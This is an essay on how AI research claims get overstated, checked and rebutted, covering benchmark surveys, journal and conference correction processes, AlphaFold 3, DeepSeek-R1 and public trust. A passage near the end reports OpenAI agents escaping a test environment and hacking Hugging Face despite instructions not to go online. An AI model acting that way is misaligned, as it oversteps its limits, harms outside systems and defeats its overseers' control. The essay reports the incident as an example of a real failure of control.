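The stronger baseline beat the network in seven of the ten cases, and the network kept a smaller advantage in the other three. The ten were mostly well-known papers on simple problems rather than a random sample. The 79% also depends on two people's judgement of what counts as a good baseline, although they counted the baseline as good whenever they were unsure.

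They also found signs of selective reporting. Physics-informed neural networks, a popular type they had left out of the main count, are known to be slower than standard methods at this task. Only 5 of 60 papers on these networks mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard methods. Researchers apparently report speed when it favors their method. The evidence covers only fluid equations, and McGreivy and Hakim do not know whether other areas of physics have the same problem.

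### Benchmarks that may not measure what they name

A benchmark score can be correct and still be poor evidence of the ability the benchmark is named after. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a score reflects that ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review, assessed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks presented at six leading conferences up to 2024. A language model first narrowed 2,189 candidate papers to 522, and 29 experts did the remaining screening and the assessment.

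Only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. This matters because many differences are small. On a test of 200 questions, one model might score 70% and another 74%. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so the second model's lead could easily be due to chance.

Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Most defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many reused questions that were easy to obtain, which can distort the result. For example, questions from an exam that bans calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score on them is weak evidence of skill at arithmetic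 with harder numbers.

When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The individual percentages are therefore approximate, but a figure as low as 16% is probably not wrong by enough to change the conclusion. Also, a weak benchmark leads to an overclaim only when someone reads too much into the score.

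### Whether company papers are worse

Nagendran and colleagues come closest to an answer because they recorded who funded each study. Academic sources funded 47 of the 81 studies, and companies funded nine. They do not compare the quality of the two groups, and nine studies would be too few for a firm conclusion. If the true rate of high-risk studies were 72% regardless of funder, all nine company-funded studies would still be high-risk by chance about one time in 20.

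The totals do show that academic research also has serious problems. Code was available for only six of the 81 studies, so at least 41 of the 47 academically funded ones (87%) had no available code. At least 24 of the 47 had a high risk of bias, because 58 of the 81 studies did and only 34 were outside this group. Academics also break promises to share data. AI Snake Oil cites a check of about 1,800 papers whose authors had said they would provide data on request, and 93% did not.

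McGreivy and Hakim did not sort their 76 papers by the authors' employers, but they list them all, so someone else could. Until someone does, these surveys do not show whether companies overstate their results more than universities do or just as much.

### What companies disclose

There is better information on how open companies are. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items about their main AI models, such as the sources of the training data and whether outsiders could reproduce the tests. It excludes universities and non-profits, so it cannot compare them with companies.

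| Edition | Companies scored | Average out of 100 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Scores fell sharply in 2025, after the team had rewritten the test. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, and 55 were new. Some became stricter, so a company no longer earned a point for a description as vague as "text generation". Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, but the totals don't show how much of that drop came from the new items.

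Evidence that does not depend on the scoring also points to a decline. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to train its 2024 model but not its next one.

IBM's score of 95 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that a business can score well, though xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the data, labour and computing behind their models.

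No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, which is the most important omission for anyone checking a benchmark score. Being able to download a model does not solve this problem. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can run such a model on new questions, but they cannot directly check whether its training data included the benchmark's questions, though any undisclosed overlap may be small.

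### Why the counts miss press releases

All four surveys draw on scientific papers. Nagendran and colleagues required peer review, McGreivy and Hakim excluded technical reports and presentations, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that they miss benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The Princeton tally excludes work on building products. But companies often make their boldest claims in announcements. For example, an OpenAI vice-president claimed on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems.

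Announcements are hard to survey. No database lists them all, so reviewers have no total from which to calculate a rate, and people delete the embarrassing ones, as the OpenAI executive did. Press releases also rarely describe a study's methods, so a reviewer usually cannot tell from one whether the study counted every patient.

Announcements may overstate results more than papers do, because caveats tend to disappear in summaries. In the medical-imaging review, 31 of the 81 papers called for further prospective studies or trials in their discussion sections, but only nine did so in their abstracts. None of the 23 abstracts that called AI superior to clinicians included that caveat. McGreivy and Hakim found three papers whose abstracts used a weaker baseline than the one in the main text or appendix. If press releases continue this pattern, surveys of papers underestimate how much overstatement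 reaches the public. Researchers could test this by collecting every announcement a company makes in a year and comparing each one with its paper, if it has one.

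## How rebuttals are published, and what stands in their way

Surveys can show that overstatement is common, but they don't correct the papers they count. To alert a paper's readers to a mistake, a critic has to publish the objection where those readers will see it. Journals have a slow procedure for this, while the machine-learning conferences where most AI research appears have almost none.

### A comment in *Nature*, step by step

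When critics submit a Matters Arising to *Nature*, as they did over the breast-screening and aftershock papers, the editors first decide whether to take it further. If they do, they send it to peer reviewers and invite the original authors to reply, according to *Corrections, Retractions and Matters Arising*, a policy page from the journal's publisher, Springer Nature. A comment should draw on what people knew when the original paper was written. This protects authors from being judged in hindsight, but it also makes a Matters Arising the wrong place to report that a newer method outperforms a company's system.

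In Climate Lab Book's *Getting a Comment published in Nature*, the climate scientist Ed Hawkins recorded the dates of one exchange, which took place when the format had another name. He and several colleagues had objected to a widely reported study of when climate change would take hold in different parts of the world. The study's margins of error were about a tenth as large as those in earlier studies.

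| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9–10 October 2013 | *Nature* publishes the study, and Hawkins emails its lead author with questions |
| 24 October | The critics send him a draft, as the journal requires. He thinks his conclusions stand, so they submit it |
| 15 November | *Nature* tells the critics that their comment and the authors' first reply have gone to reviewers |
| 5 December | Two of three reviewers broadly agree with the critics; the third thinks the exchange is not worth publishing |
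| 10 January 2014 | The critics submit a revised version |
| 18 February | *Nature* provisionally accepts it after further review |
| 17 April | *Nature* decides that it is too long |
| 29 April | *Nature* accepts a shorter version |
| 3 July | The comment and the reply appear online |

The critics wrote their first draft in two weeks, but the rebuttal took more than eight months to appear. A rebuttal to Google's breast-screening paper took about as long in 2020. In that time, an AI company may well have replaced the disputed system.

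Hawkins also objected to the reply. He and the reviewers had pointed out errors in it in February, and he thought the main one remained in July. *Nature* answered that authors have a right to reply and that a reply does not have to meet the same standards as an article. Another scientist then complained that the reply cited her paper as support when her paper argued the opposite, and the journal changed nothing. This is one side's account of one dispute, but it is a reason not to assume that a published reply has passed the same checks as the comment it answers.

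The rule that critics contact the authors first is sensible, since some objections turn out to be misunderstandings. eLife, a biology journal, asks critics for evidence that they tried, ideally the emails. But nobody can make an author reply. Rajiv Shah wrote to the aftershock study's first author about possible data leakage and got no answer.

### How often journals publish criticism, and what it changes

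*Nature* is more accommodating than many journals. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022) covers 330 leading journals in 22 fields and reports that 37% offered no way to submit criticism. Among the others, where limits were stated, the median was 1,000 words and 12 weeks from publication. The *New England Journal of Medicine* allowed letters of 175 words within three weeks, and *The Lancet* 250 words within two. A letter of that length can point out a flaw in reasoning but has no room for a re-analysis. The time limits are harder to defend, because an error still needs correcting after the deadline. The San Diego team's first rebuild of Google's chip system came out about two years after the paper it tested.

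The researchers then drew a random sample of 2,066 articles from 2018, all in journals that accepted criticism. Only 39 (1.9%) were linked to a published critique. Those 39 articles had 58 critiques in total, 51 of which contained no new data or analysis. Authors replied to 44 of the critiques and said in 41 of the replies that their conclusions stood. Two critiques led to a correction.

These numbers could mean that authors rarely admit mistakes, or that most of the critics were wrong. Hardwicke and colleagues did not judge who was right. (One of the colleagues, John Ioannidis, had signed the commentary on Google's breast-screening paper.) Most of the 58 were short letters or web comments on medical studies, so they are a poor guide to AI disputes in which critics reran the code.

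A comment leaves the original paper unchanged. Editors can also publish several kinds of notice, which press reports often confuse with one another.

| Notice | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Outside critics dispute the paper, and its authors usually reply | The 2020 criticism of Google's breast-screening paper |
| Correction | The paper contains an error that does not overturn its conclusion | A wrong number in a table of results |
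| Addendum | The authors add or clarify information | The training settings missing from the breast-screening paper |
| Editor's note | The journal is looking into concerns | *Nature*'s 2023 note on Google's chip paper |
| Expression of concern | The editors warn of serious concerns about the paper's integrity | ACM's notice on Markov's article about the chip paper |
| Retraction | The editors no longer have confidence in the conclusion | The *Scientific Reports* study of earthquakes in Los Angeles |

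Springer Nature puts an editor's note only on the web version of a paper and does not send it to databases, so someone reading a downloaded copy of the chip paper during the year-long investigation would not have seen it. An expression of concern does go to databases such as PubMed. An addendum, according to the Royal Society's *Correcting the literature*, is for extra information and is "not a forum for debate", so authors can fill a gap without anyone ruling on whether the critics were right. Honest mistakes are also grounds for retraction, so a retraction is not necessarily an accusation.

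### Why conferences have no equivalent

Most AI researchers prefer conferences to journals because conferences are faster and get more attention. The largest are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why mistakes there often go uncorrected in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. Volunteers review the submissions within a few weeks, and the conference publishes the accepted papers. It has no permanent editors who could later attach a correction to a paper or retract it. Only the authors can withdraw a paper, and they seldom do, even after admitting a mistake.

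Better reviewing would help, but it would be hard to find enough reviewers. Schaeffer and colleagues count more than 27,000 submissions to NeurIPS in 2025, about ten times as many as a decade earlier. Finding a deep flaw also usually takes more time than reviewers have.

Some mistakes therefore stay in circulation. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a formula for how much a language model's output changes if the model writes *n* answers and a scoring program keeps the best one:

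change = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The change here is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and the logarithm is natural. For 16 answers the formula gives about 1.8. Other researchers later showed that the formula gives only an upper limit. If a model always writes the same answer, for example, choosing the best of 16 changes nothing, so the true value is 0. Several teams had used the formula before this was shown, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had gone back to check whether the original results would change. Those results may still hold.

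A 2014 Google paper introduced Doc2Vec, a way of turning documents into lists of numbers. Researchers have cited it nearly 14,000 times. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, its second author has said publicly that the first author's results could not be reproduced. Readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

### What critics use instead

The quickest outlet is social media. One researcher found that a team had compared its new training method with a badly tuned baseline, but he posted the finding only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a paper about it. Posts like this reach people within hours, and some are correct. But the outcome can depend on who has more followers, and arguments turn personal. There is no referee to clear a team that is wrongly accused, and a team that did overstate its results can wait until people lose interest.

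Preprints are more careful and easier to find later. Mikkel Juelsholt used one to report that a material Microsoft had presented as new had been known since 1972. Nobody has to check a preprint before it is posted, though, and readers caught an error in the first version of Lawsen's reply to Apple.

ICLR reviews papers publicly on OpenReview, a website where anyone can comment on a submission. The comments have no official weight, and few people read them afterwards. Schaeffer reports having used the site to show that a submission left out contradictory evidence. The area chair, who oversees a group of reviews, rejected the paper, but a more senior organiser overruled the decision and the conference gave the paper a prominent slot. Schaeffer was a party to this dispute, and the senior organiser may have had good reasons.

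Some peer-reviewed journals publish criticism. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which reviews papers all year round, invites reproducibility studies and gives them a special certificate. *Distill* published a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. The critique has about 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. Critiques need not be cited as often as discoveries, but most people who rely on the original paper have probably never seen the critique.

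The reproducibility challenge is the most organised of these efforts. Joelle Pineau, another of the breast-screening critics, started it at ICLR in 2018. Participants choose a published paper, try to reproduce it and report their results. It has been especially popular with students, and a course at the University of Amsterdam built its curriculum around it.

### The proposal for a "Refutations and Critiques" track

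Schaeffer and colleagues want the big conferences to set up a separate track for papers that challenge earlier ones. Critics can already submit to the main tracks, and one critique of reinforcement-learning research won an award at NeurIPS in 2021. But reviewers who do not care about the original paper tend to find a critique of it dull, and those who worked on it may be hostile. Schaeffer and colleagues cite as a precedent the track for datasets and benchmarks, which NeurIPS created because its ordinary reviewing undervalued that work.

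They avoided the word "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still mislead. Their example is "model collapse", the prediction that AI models will quickly get worse as they train on text written by earlier models. The experiments were sound on their own terms, but each new model learned only from the previous model's output. When other researchers kept the human-written data and added the synthetic data, they found little or no decline. Rerunning the original code would not have revealed the problem, which was the assumption that synthetic data would replace human-written data.

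In the proposed track, critics would submit on the usual conference timetable, and the original authors would take part in the review. Reviewers would judge whether a critique was rigorous and constructive, and whether it concerned a central claim of an influential paper. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticised. Researchers could also criticise their own earlier work. The team released a sample critique of a paper that ICLR had selected for a talk in 2025.

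The rule that reviewers should reject submissions that only challenge errors of attribution needs more thought. On the strictest reading, it would exclude one of the proposal's own examples, a complaint by Francesco Orabona, who co-wrote the proposal, that the main contribution of a prize-winning ICML paper was eight years old. It would also exclude most of the criticism of OpenAI's mathematics, which was about credit and novelty.

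The proposal acknowledges that a track for refutations could attract petty or hostile submissions, and relies on its reviewing rules to keep them out. It also acknowledges that refutations can be wrong. In one recent case, critics reported that a defence against adversarial examples did not work, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. The proposal suggests stricter review, perhaps with several rounds of discussion between the two sides. That would help, but the reviewers would come from the same overworked pool that let the original mistakes through. The evidence for the proposal is mostly anecdotal, as the team behind it admits, and team members wrote some of the rebuttals it praises. Nobody seems to have counted how many sound critiques the main tracks reject.

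A track of this kind can only help with claims that are specific enough to be proved wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who made this point in 2020 about InstaHide, a method for disguising private images so that others can train a model on them. He complained that its inventors called the method private "without ever saying what that means". Nobody could prove that an attack had broken it, because the inventors could always answer that they had meant some other kind of privacy. Differential privacy sets a numerical limit, so a critic can show that a system exceeds it. Likewise, outsiders can't test whether a product is "revolutionary", but they can test whether a chip layout uses less wire than a rival's.

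NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position paper track, where Schaeffer and colleagues could make their case to the people who run such conferences. As of late 2026, no major machine-learning conference appears to have adopted it. The closest equivalent is the reproducibility challenge, which became an official part of NeurIPS in 2026. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, TMLR must first accept a paper, and a committee then decides whether it suits the track. Researchers are due to present the chosen papers in Sydney between 6 and 13 December.

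The new track meets some of the proposal's aims. It is equally open to failed and successful reproductions, and it accepts studies that test a claim in new settings, so a paper like the one on model collapse might qualify. But the announcement doesn't mention linking these studies to the papers they test or letting the original authors formally reply. A critic who found a flaw just by reading a paper would probably still have to publish elsewhere.

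### AlphaFold 3 and the missing code

Journals' rules on disclosure also affect criticism, because critics can do little with a paper that leaves out essential details. *Nature*'s policy is that authors should make their code available on reasonable request, but on 8 May 2024 it published a paper on AlphaFold 3 without the code.

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes that proteins form together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including drugs. Readers got pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, instead of the program itself. They also got a website for non-commercial use that allowed ten predictions a day, so a test on 1,000 cases would take 100 days. The website did not accept new drug-like molecules, so outsiders could not test one of the paper's central claims.

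Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, protested in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They estimated that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and thought the paper disclosed about as much as one would expect from an announcement on a company website. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, he told the editors that publishing without the code would be a mistake, and they did not show him the revised version. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the end of May.

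The protesters wanted access to AlphaFold 3 and did not say it was inaccurate. Stephanie Wankowicz told GEN that researchers wanted access because "this is probably really good science". They had already seen what access could achieve with AlphaFold 2, whose code was public. A team at Columbia and Harvard had rebuilt it and found, for instance, that it could roughly predict one common kind of protein structure after training only on another.

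*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal sometimes makes exceptions, for example for biosecurity reasons, and then asks for a substitute such as pseudocode. A *Nature* editorial added that most of the world's research is privately funded and never reaches a peer-reviewed journal, so journals should work with companies to publish more of it.

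The editorial has a point, since a company that dislikes a journal's terms can publish a blog post and face no reviewers. But readers trust a *Nature* paper partly because they assume that reviewers could check it, and here a reviewer said that he could not. Biosecurity is also a doubtful explanation for the restrictions, because DeepMind's John Jumper reportedly said that the company had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the added risk. Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia* attributes the restrictions to a commercial interest in protecting Isomorphic's work on new drugs. That interest is legitimate, but it does not explain why *Nature* should waive a rule that applies to university scientists. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* suggested a better compromise, which was for the company to post a preprint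 and wait to publish in a journal until it could release everything.

After the criticism, DeepMind promised to release the model within six months, and did so. Isomorphic Labs announced on 11 November 2024 that the code and the trained model were available for academic use. Later that month, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) recorded the code's release in an addendum to the paper. The addendum covers the inference code, which runs the trained model, and does not mention the training code. Academic researchers can therefore test AlphaFold 3 on as many new molecules as they like, as the critics had most urgently demanded, but they cannot repeat the training with the released code.

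### DeepSeek-R1 under review

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek let anyone download its reasoning model R1 and described it in a preprint. It then submitted the work to *Nature*, which published the reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review.

The reviewers got DeepSeek to explain more about its methods, its safety tests and the kinds of data it had used, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They also raised the rumour that R1 had learned by copying the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI, but that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which would have contained AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, one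 of the reviewers, could not be completely sure that R1 had not copied OpenAI's models, but he noted that other laboratories had got good results with DeepSeek's method without any copying. They could replicate the method because DeepSeek had published so much.

The reviewers also had DeepSeek tone down its descriptions of the model as if it were a person, but some remain. In the published version, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe an "aha moment" in which the model began to use the word "wait" much more often.

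Peer review produced a more precise figure for the cost of training R1, $294,000, which appeared in the paper's supplement. Scientific American reported in a subheading that a start-up had made the model "for $300,000". This was misleading because R1 is built on another DeepSeek model that cost about $6 million, as the article explains, so the $294,000 was only about 5% of the total.

DeepSeek did not publish its training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by an AI-governance researcher writing in Springer Nature Research Communities, complains that the 83-page supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* paper gives the number of mathematics problems and code samples but not their sources. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for data leakage. Even so, anyone could run R1 on new questions months before the paper appeared. The paper's peer review shows that a company can answer outside referees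 about a commercially important model, but it is less clear that a company with a secret model would agree to do so.

### What companies let their own staff publish

Employees often know a system's weaknesses better than outsiders do, but they usually need permission to write about them. Google, for example, refused to publish an internal study of its chip-design system. A better-known dispute began in late 2020 over a paper on the risks of large language models, later published as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, had written it with colleagues at Google and the University of Washington. The paper warned about the energy needed for training, the prejudices in text from the internet, and how easily people mistake fluent text for understanding.

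Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if the company would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says the company fired her.

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's research division, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff. He said the team had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline instead of two weeks, and had ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient and less biased. Missing references are a real fault that any reviewer might raise, but the usual remedy is to add them, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper, which came out in March 2021. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for sensitive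 topics that year, and had asked that at least three papers not portray its technology negatively. That makes it harder to see the objections to Gebru's paper as purely scientific.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules again. Current and former researchers described a tougher approval process and a six-month delay for generative AI papers that the company considered strategically important. Some said it had become reluctant to publish results that would help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. The worry about competitors is understandable, since Google's rivals built their products on the Transformer. DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

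A company can publish many papers and still give readers a skewed picture if it withholds unfavorable results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's researchers compare its model with a rival's on 20 tasks, write one paper per task, and win on ten. If managers approve all ten wins but only four of the losses, the published record shows the company ahead on ten of 14 tasks, or 71%, instead of 50%. All 14 papers could be accurate, leaving no errors to correct through Matters Arising or a refutations track.

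## What surveys and behaviour show about trust in company research

A reader who suspects that a company withholds unfavourable results has good reason to discount the results it does publish. Researchers have tested whether readers do this, mostly in medicine, where drug companies have long paid for trials.

### Experiments with funding labels

In the best-known experiment, published in 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes the design. Each summary described a trial of high, medium or low quality. It named the funder as the US National Institutes of Health or a large drug company, or did not mention funding. The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but among trials of equal quality they found the company-funded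 ones less credible and were less willing to act on them.

This worried the researchers. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health-law centre at Harvard, quotes their view that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of its credibility". NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) supported the doctors' scepticism.

Doctors can be rational to trust company research less even when its summary is otherwise identical to that of an independent study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all new drugs work, and that independent trials report success for 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. A drug with a successful trial then has a 0.40/(0.40 + 0.025) = 94% chance of working. If companies reanalyse disappointing trials until 20% of the useless drugs look successful, the chance falls to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.10) = 80%. The right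 discount depends on how much more biased company research is, and nobody has measured that for AI papers.

Other experiments had mixed results on whether readers trust research less when they know a company was involved. *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* (Lacasse and Leo, 2011) found a large drop in trust among hospital clinicians. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) did not find a drop among French family doctors, and neither did *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) among Dutch psychiatrists.

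| Readers | What they read | Effect of disclosing company ties |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians | An invented antidepressant study | Credibility score 31% lower |
| 269 American internists | Three invented drug trials each | Lower credibility |
| 354 French family doctors | One of 75 real trial summaries | No large effect |
| 395 Dutch psychiatrists | One invented antipsychotic trial | No effect found |

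According to the NEJM post, the American internists knew that the study was about funding disclosure. The French and Dutch doctors did not, which may explain the different results. People who know that a researcher is interested in funding will probably pay more attention to it. This is only a guess, because the groups also differed in other ways, but it suggests that the American result overstates the effect of funding disclosure on a busy doctor skimming a journal.

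The Dutch study also shows that people can express distrust without acting on it. The psychiatrists rated the trial's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it did not, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet when Tijdink and colleagues later asked them whether company funding harms the validity of results, their average agreement was 6.9 out of 10. The trial's outcome affected their credibility ratings much more. They gave 4.29 when the new drug beat the existing one and 5.10 when it did not, perhaps because they knew that journals publish too many successes.

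Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment with AI research, giving scientists the same paper under a company's name and a university's. The related study *LLM or Human?* (2026) examined whether people trust a research summary less if they learn that AI wrote it. It cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people consistently lost trust in someone who disclosed using AI. This work concerns how a text was written, not who paid for the research behind it.

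### What Americans say about AI companies

The largest recent poll on trust comes from an AI company, Anthropic (2026), which commissioned the polling firm YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over in November and December 2025. One question was whom they trusted to decide how AI is developed and used.

| Institution | Share who trust it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
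| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

Only 15% of people in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make the decisions, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate a result so unflattering to its own industry. But a person can believe a company's test results without wanting it to set the rules. In the same survey, 75% said that AI was at least as good as humans at research, so at least 60% must have held that view without trusting the companies.

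Other polls measure general attitudes to AI. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an index of these attitudes based on responses from more than 7,300 US adults. The index stood at 42 out of 100 in October 2026, meaning opinion was more negative than positive. OpenAI released its 722 mathematics manuscripts that month, but the index covers topics such as jobs and economic growth, so it cannot show whether respondents had followed the arguments over mathematics.

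The word "AI" is a problem for pollsters because it covers things, such as spam filters, that people are unlikely to mean when they say they distrust AI. In *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, the political scientist David Karpf (2026) complains that the word now covers everyday software, the most advanced models and products that do not exist yet. He gives the example of a journalist who tried to avoid AI for 48 hours and had to give up email because Gmail filters spam with machine learning.

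### What Anthropic's staff expect and the public does not

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports large differences. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives further figures.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
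| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Average share of my working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 26% | 59% |

The rows about work cover employed adults, and the last row covers only those who use AI at work.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. They also agreed that unemployment would be higher if AI took over more of people's work. The researchers therefore think the groups differ in their experience of AI's abilities rather than in their views of how the labour market works.

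Staff may know more, since they can use models before the public does. But people who expect fast progress are also more likely to apply for a job at an AI company, and many staff have a financial stake in their company. The survey cannot separate these explanations. It also had no question about whether people believed what companies say, so the gap does not measure distrust. The public is hardly dismissive, since 39% expect a Nobel-level discovery within about four years. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September, after the survey, makes the staff's answer look less extravagant.

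### Leaving, staying and buying

Some scientists have changed what they do. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, the biologist in the dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery, stopped using Claude, but he was worried about how the company handles data, not whether its models work. Nobody seems to have counted how many mathematicians answered the Association for Human Mathematics' call to stop working with OpenAI. Signatures on the Fields medallists' declaration are weaker evidence of a change in behaviour, because signing doesn't require one. One signatory, Martin Hairer, even joined the group that advises AI companies on releasing mathematics.

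Journalists sometimes describe a broader loss of faith, as in The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*, though that article opens with the cardiologist Eric Topol, a self-described "superfan" of DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis. No survey seems to have asked scientists whether they believe a result less when a company reports it.

Most users have kept using language models. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 65% of US adults had used one in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. In the same poll, 69% expected AI to weaken the bonds between people. Businesses are also buying AI. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services will give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, and that DXC, another large technology company, will build it into systems for banks and airlines.

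These choices are weak evidence of whether buyers believe the research. A firm can ignore every published benchmark and try a model on its own work for a month, just as a hospital can test a sepsis alarm on its own patients. Buyers may also feel they have no better supplier. Investors' decisions are even harder to interpret. The lead researchers on Google's chip-design paper founded a company during the dispute over the paper. Anyone who invested may have judged the critics wrong, never heard of them, or decided the team was worth backing anyway.

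### Companies that invite outsiders to check

Several companies now ask outsiders to check their results, sometimes soon after public criticism. OpenAI did so after the embarrassment over the ten Erdős problems, and did so again with its "shepherds" after the Fields medallists objected. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital on its study of real patients. When Anthropic announced its survey, it pointed to its proposal for mandatory independent safety testing of the most advanced models.

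These checks are valuable, but how valuable depends on who chooses the results to check. Suppose a company has 100 results and sends its 20 strongest to outside experts, who confirm all of them. If a quarter of the other 80 are wrong, the company has 20 false results even though every result the experts checked was confirmed. An outside group that picked 20 of the 100 at random would expect to find about four false ones.

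It also matters who chooses the experts and whether they can publish unfavourable results. The mathematicians' independent advisory group was better in this respect than shepherds picked by OpenAI. Americans trust independent experts far more than AI companies, so a company stands to gain from such a check, but perhaps only if the experts still look independent afterwards, and nobody has tested this.

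### Whom policymakers should believe

Timnit Gebru's departure from Google followed a dispute over a critical paper she had written with the linguist Emily Bender and others. In September 2026 the two published *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* in *MIT Technology Review*. Gebru and Bender (2026) review several company announcements about hacking and mathematics, and argue that the claims looked weaker once experts in each field examined them. In their view, the hacking incidents were mainly security failures, and the mathematics was less new than it seemed.

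Gebru and Bender also object to the companies' vocabulary. They argue that when a company says a "rogue model" broke into another firm's computers, it makes its product sound powerful and shifts the blame from the people who built and ran it. They conclude that policymakers should resist the companies' sense of urgency and take advice from independent experts. Bender similarly urged policymakers in Scientific American in 2023 to "draw on solid scholarship".

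The strongest evidence for this advice is that specialists can quickly spot errors that general readers would miss. A minister who had read only the announcements about the ten Erdős problems and DeepMind's crystals would have misjudged both, but Thomas Bloom spotted the error in the first and two chemists spotted errors in the second.

Independent experts have also confirmed some of the most striking company claims, so the advice does not justify assuming that such claims are false. They verified the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, and the 2026 NHS study supported Google's claim that its system misses fewer breast cancers. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is correct, although it relied on other people's ideas, which supports Gebru and Bender's point about novelty.

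In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) argues from the political left against blanket distrust. Many of Phillips's allies dismiss warnings about dangerous AI as "criti-hype", exaggeration that helps the companies by making their products seem formidable. Phillips responds with events from the same summer, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face despite instructions not to go online. Poor security can explain how the agents got in, as Gebru and Bender say, but it does not explain why they tried. An official who dismissed the incident as marketing would have missed a real capability and a failure of control.

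Karpf, a sceptic, accepts that AI "isn't vaporware" (a product that a company advertises but never delivers), but he applies that word to the future the industry promises. Outsiders can test claims about what a model does now, and many such claims have held up. Policymakers have more reason to be wary of promises about 2030, whoever makes them, because outsiders cannot test those.

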